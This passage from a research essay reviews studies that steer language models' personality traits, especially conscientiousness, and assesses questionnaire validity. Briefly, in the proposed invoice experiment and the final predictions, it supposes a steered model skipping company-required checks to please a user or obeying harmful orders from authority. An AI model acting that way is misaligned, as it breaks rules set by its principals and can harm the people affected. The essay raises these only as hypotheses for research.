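The ratings probably exaggerate the side effects, though. Every number in the table is a multiple of one ninth, and the BFI has nine conscientiousness items. The numbers for the other vectors likewise fit the item counts of their own traits. So Bhandari and colleagues seem to have tested each vector only on questions about its own trait and had the judge rate those answers for all five traits. An answer about being a reliable worker easily reads as kind and calm too. We can't tell from these ratings whether the conscientiousness vector makes the model kinder when someone asks it for comfort.

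The correction itself may also be flawed. The steering method comes from the group's 2025 paper on layer selection, in which Bhandari and colleagues project every trait vector onto a few shared dimensions before adding it. If they did the same here with fewer than five dimensions, the vectors they added were no longer all at right angles to each other.

The 2025 paper has its own evidence that the traits overlap. It used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, on the five trait vectors in four models. The first component accounted for 50% to 56% of the variation, compared with about 25% if the traits were unrelated. The first three components together accounted for 93% to 96%, but this is weaker evidence because there were only five vectors. Five vectors of equal length at right angles would already give 75%, since centring them leaves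 four equal components.

Other researchers report much less interference. In *PERSONA* (2026), the trait vectors were nearly at right angles. A vector for nervousness changed carelessness by only 18% as much as it changed nervousness, and in the direction one would expect from people. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) trains the trait vectors one after another, so that each allows for the shifts caused by earlier ones. This removed most of the overlap, and the paper reports independent control of several traits at once. The amount of interference therefore depends partly on how researchers build the vectors, and a conscientiousness vector with few side effects may well be possible.

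Conscientiousness could also be too mixed a target. Frising and Balcells suggest that their vectors, which average over many different items and characters, represent an "average personality" that may not mean much to the model. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, examined combinations of traits directly, using eight styles of thinking from Carl Jung's psychology. They made one vector from characters who scored high on two styles together, and tried to rebuild it from the vectors for each style:

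u₁₂ = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + remainder

The matching pair of vectors rebuilt it better than unrelated pairs did, but left a substantial remainder in all three models. If facets of conscientiousness work the same way, adding a vector for hard work to one for dutifulness would not quite give the vector for a person who has both. Zai and colleagues compared only the directions, so we don't know whether the remainder affects behaviour.

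### Stability and plasticity

In people, the Big Five traits correlate in a fairly regular pattern, and many psychologists group them into two broader traits, the Big Two. Stability combines conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism, and is roughly the tendency to keep goals, relationships and moods steady. Plasticity combines extraversion and openness, and is roughly the tendency to seek out new things.

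Blas and colleagues tested whether steering reproduces this pattern. They steered each trait up and down, raising the strength in equal steps from zero to its best setting, and scored the model's open answers for all five traits at each step. They then calculated how the other traits correlated with the steered one. They counted a pair as matching the Big Two only if the correlation had the expected sign in all four cases (each trait steered up and down).

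| Pair of traits | Expected correlation | Models that matched, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | Positive | 10 |
| Neuroticism and agreeableness | Negative | 9 |
| Extraversion and openness | Positive | 4 |
| Neuroticism and conscientiousness | Negative | 1 |

That makes 24 matches out of 52, or 46%, and no model matched on all four pairs. Blas and colleagues conclude that the pattern differs from the Big Two and may reveal a gap between what models learn and human psychology.

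However, 46%, or 24 of 52 pairs, is a better result than it sounds, because all four signs have to match. If the signs were random and independent, a pair would match one time in 16, giving about 3 matches. If steering up and steering down always had opposite effects, only two signs would be independent, and chance would give 13. Agreeableness is clearly linked to the other two parts of stability, but neuroticism and conscientiousness are not linked to each other. This is odd because Bhandari and colleagues found that conscientiousness steering lowered neuroticism by 1.6 to 2 points. The most likely reason for the difference is that Bhandari and colleagues had a judge rate answers about work habits, whereas Blas and colleagues scored answers to a wide range of situations, apparently with their small classifiers.

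Blas and colleagues also summarise each model's side effects as the average size of these correlations. It was 0.7 in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, for example, and 0.4 in Qwen3-8B. They describe this average as how much the other traits move per unit of steering, but a correlation doesn't measure that. A trait that rose by only a tenth of a point in a perfectly straight line would have a correlation of 1.0. The figures show that other traits often move steadily as the steering strength rises, but they don't show how far those traits move.

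### A direction for the helpful professional

Part of the overlap may come from a much broader direction in the model. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles. They averaged the activations for each role and found the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, it ran from theatrical or fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professionals, such as reviewers and consultants. The answers the models gave without any role lay almost at the professional end.

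The Assistant Axis is the average activation in those ordinary answers minus the average over the roles, so it is a mean-difference vector. It is close to the main direction of difference between roles, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, the main direction had "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" at the Assistant's end and "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter" at the other. The link with conscientiousness varied in strength between models. "Conscientious" was among the five traits closest to Gemma's ordinary answers and "meticulous" was among Qwen's five, but Llama's five were "strategic", "patient", "diplomatic", "generous" and "supportive".

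Much of this direction seems to come from ordinary human writing. Lu and colleagues also steered two base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Steering towards the Assistant led them to describe themselves as friendly and kind, with supportive jobs such as therapist or consultant. Gemma's self-descriptions also became less outgoing and less anxious. Anthropic, which helped run the research programme behind the paper, suggests that the Assistant inherits properties of such characters.

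A conscientiousness vector v could therefore be partly a push towards the Assistant. If a is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, any vector can be split into

v = (v · a) a + r

where r is whatever lies at right angles to the axis. With a cosine of 0.5 between v and a, for instance, removing the Assistant part would leave r with 87% of the original length. None of the studies that steered conscientiousness reports this cosine, although it would take little work to calculate.

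Indirect evidence suggests that the conscientiousness vector overlaps somewhat with the Assistant axis. The vector made Llama 3 8B seem kinder, calmer and less outgoing, and Gemma's self-descriptions changed in the same way when Lu and colleagues steered it towards the Assistant. The axis would also explain why steering conscientiousness down usually changes more than steering it up, since a model already near the Assistant end has more room to move away from it than towards it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of 53 traits, found the same pattern in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Steering towards "dependable", a trait closely related to conscientiousness, lowered the model's score for that trait by 0.5, while steering towards "impolite" raised its impoliteness score by 41.

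### Three readings

The results so far allow at least three accounts of what a conscientiousness vector changes.

On the trait reading, the model has a disposition that organises its behaviour, much as conscientiousness does in a person. This claim is behind what Zhang and colleagues called "functional faithfulness" in January. They used the term for the finding that changing one feature shifts many kinds of answer in ways that fit the trait. They take this to mean that the feature is part of the model's reasoning and does more than trigger certain words. By July they had dropped the name and wrote of "trait-like representations", but the argument is much the same.

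On the stereotype reading, the model has learned how people describe conscientious characters, and the vector makes it write like one. This can change behaviour as well as words. Careful accountants in novels check their invoices, so a model continuing such a story may check them too. But the model would be copying what people believe about conscientiousness, including any mistakes or omissions.

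The steering vector may move the model towards answers that most people would approve of. Conscientiousness scores would then rise because the careful answer is usually also the approved one. The Assistant Axis is a plausible candidate for this direction, although it covers more than approval.

| Test | Trait | Stereotype | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and careless answers that people approve of equally | Picks the careful one | Picks the careful one | No preference |
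| Long task in which nobody will read the details | Fewer skipped steps | Careful language, with less change in the work | Little change |
| Other traits | Move as they do in people | Move as people imagine they do | All move in the approved direction |
| Facts about conscientious people that would surprise most readers | Appear in the model | Mostly absent | Absent |

The approval reading explains several results that are hard to explain on the trait reading. On SocialEval, lowering neuroticism, openness or extraversion improved responsibility at least as much as raising conscientiousness did, which makes sense if all of these vectors push the model towards the sensible answer. The approval reading also fits the rise in agreeableness that Bhandari and colleagues found. But if approval were the whole explanation, conscientiousness should rise whenever neuroticism falls, since calm and careful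 answers both win approval. Blas and colleagues found that link in only one of 13 models.

The best evidence for the stereotype reading is how researchers make the vectors. Nearly all of them come from descriptions of people or from a model playing a part, so they very likely carry the stereotype. Sun and Zhang's forgiveness vector fits this reading because it made only the model's language more forgiving. Their altruism vector did make the model more generous, but this also fits the stereotype reading, since generous characters in stories give money away.

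The evidence that steering changes something like the human trait is less distinctive. Chen, Wang and colleagues' neuron steering mostly moved scores in the directions that research on people had suggested, but an ordinary reader would guess most of those directions too. The match therefore doesn't show whether the model has something like the trait or has learned what people commonly believe about it. Zhang and colleagues' comparison with human research has the same weakness, since most people would already expect conscientious workers to be responsible.

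A better test would be whether a steered model reproduces surprising findings, such as the link between a need for order and worse performance in managers, which would be harder to explain by stereotype. The model's training data might include that research, so results published after its training would be the most convincing.

### An experiment that would separate them

A researcher could start by splitting a conscientiousness vector into its Assistant part and the remainder, r. They could then steer the model with the full vector, each part, and a random vector of the same length in turn, and have it do two things each time.

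In the first test, the model chooses between two answers that people have rated as equally desirable. For example, the choice might be between leaving a friend's party early to finish a report and staying to help the friend clear up. Psychologists use such matched choices because a person who only wants to look good has no reason to prefer either answer. If the full vector moved the model towards the report, approval could not be the whole explanation. If r did too, the Assistant Axis wouldn't be responsible either.

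The second is the invoice task, except that the user says checking the contracts seems a waste of time, although the company's rules require it. The researcher scores the log of what the model opened and paid separately from the messages it wrote. A vector that acted on a real disposition should improve the log's score. One that mostly carried the stereotype should improve the messages' score more than the log's, and one that only made the model more eager to please might lead it to skip the checks.

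The log alone wouldn't prove that the model has the trait, because a model can imitate a careful clerk very thoroughly. The difference between having the trait and imitating it may not matter much to a developer who wants the invoices paid correctly. It becomes important when the model encounters a situation that stories about careful clerks don't cover.

### Can a human test measure a model's personality?

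All three readings assume that the tests measure something worth explaining. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, argue that human personality tests can't be used to infer a model's personality. They first compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with about a million people who had taken a 50-item Big Five questionnaire online. After flipping the scores on the reversed items, where agreement lowers the trait score, they calculated

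agree bias = average score on normal items − average score on reversed items

Someone who answers consistently scores about 0, and someone who strongly agrees with everything scores 5 − 1 = 4. People averaged close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, which is unusual but within the human range, and the other two models scored 1.5.

Sühr and colleagues then had each model answer the 60-item BFI-2 in the role of 100 different personas, and looked for items whose scores rose and fell together. In people, the items form five clean groups, one for each trait. None of the models showed those groups, whichever way the researchers presented the questions. The test therefore lacks measurement invariance, which means that people and models with the same level of a trait should give the same pattern of answers:

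F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

Here F is the distribution of answers x, w is the level of the trait, and v is the respondent's group. Without this property, a conscientiousness score of 4 can mean different things for a person and a model.

The agree bias is a smaller problem for steering experiments than for describing a model's personality. If a vector raised every raw rating by b points, the trait score would change by

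b × (normal items − reversed items) / (all items)

The BFI has five normal items and four reversed ones for conscientiousness, so a vector that raised every rating by a full point would add only 0.11 to the score. The missing groups are a more serious problem, because they suggest that the Big Five may not be the natural way to divide up a model's answers. But some of the personas included only details such as a love of hiking, which are weak evidence about most of the five traits, and all three models are old.

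The main case for using the tests comes from Gregory Serapio-García and colleagues, first in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) and later in the peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. They gave each of 18 models two personality tests 1,250 times, varying the instructions and a short biography for the model to adopt. They then checked whether the answers were consistent, whether the two tests agreed on each trait, whether different traits stayed distinct, and whether the scores were related to other measures as they are in people. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the two tests' scores for the same trait correlated at about .80 to .90 in the largest instruction-tuned models. Prompts that set a personality also changed the text the models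 then wrote.

The same 2026 paper replies that such results show that the scores are stable, but not that they mean what they would in a person. This seems right, because two questionnaires would agree just as well if the model had a clear idea of the character in the biography and answered both as that character, as in the stereotype reading. Writing new questions for models doesn't solve the problem by itself, since the paper used a questionnaire made for them and still found a gap between self-reports and behaviour.

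In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave questionnaires and behavioural tasks to 56 models and large samples of people. They concluded that the models' apparent profiles come largely from the tests rather than the models themselves.

The two sides disagree less than it seems about what a steering experiment can show. A questionnaire can reliably detect that a vector changed a model's answers, which is roughly what Serapio-García and colleagues established. Sühr and colleagues are right that a questionnaire score can't show that the model became "more conscientious" in the human sense, which would take evidence from outside the questionnaire.

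### How the predictions turned out

Research on people suggested five predictions for a model steered towards conscientiousness. None has clearly come true, mostly because nobody has run the right test.

1. Goal, rule and responsibility tasks should gain more than creative or social ones. This is unmet for responsibility, which did not stand out from the social abilities on SocialEval. It is untested for goals and rules, because the published tables leave out those scores.

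2. Long tasks should show a larger effect than short ones. This is untested. No study has compared the two with the same conscientiousness vector.

3. The gains should level off as the steering strength rises, and the model should then become rigid. This is untested. The steady rise that Blas and colleagues found was in trait scores, not in how well the model worked. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* found that "protocol-rigid" was one of the easiest traits to steer towards in its Qwen model, so a model can certainly become rigid. Whether too much conscientiousness steering has that effect is unknown.

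4. Agreeableness should improve rule-following about as much as conscientiousness does, neuroticism should make it worse, and extraversion and openness should have little effect. The main comparison is untested, since neither agreeableness nor conscientiousness has a published rule-following score. Raising neuroticism did lower the score, but so did raising extraversion or openness, and all three drops could be chance.

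5. The model should become more willing to carry out a harmful order from someone in authority. This is untested, and the Assistant Axis gives a reason to expect the opposite. Lu and colleagues found that steering towards the Assistant made models much less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a harmful character. If a conscientiousness vector works mainly by moving the model in that direction, it should make the model refuse more often, which would be good news for developers and a clear difference from the contestants in the French game show.
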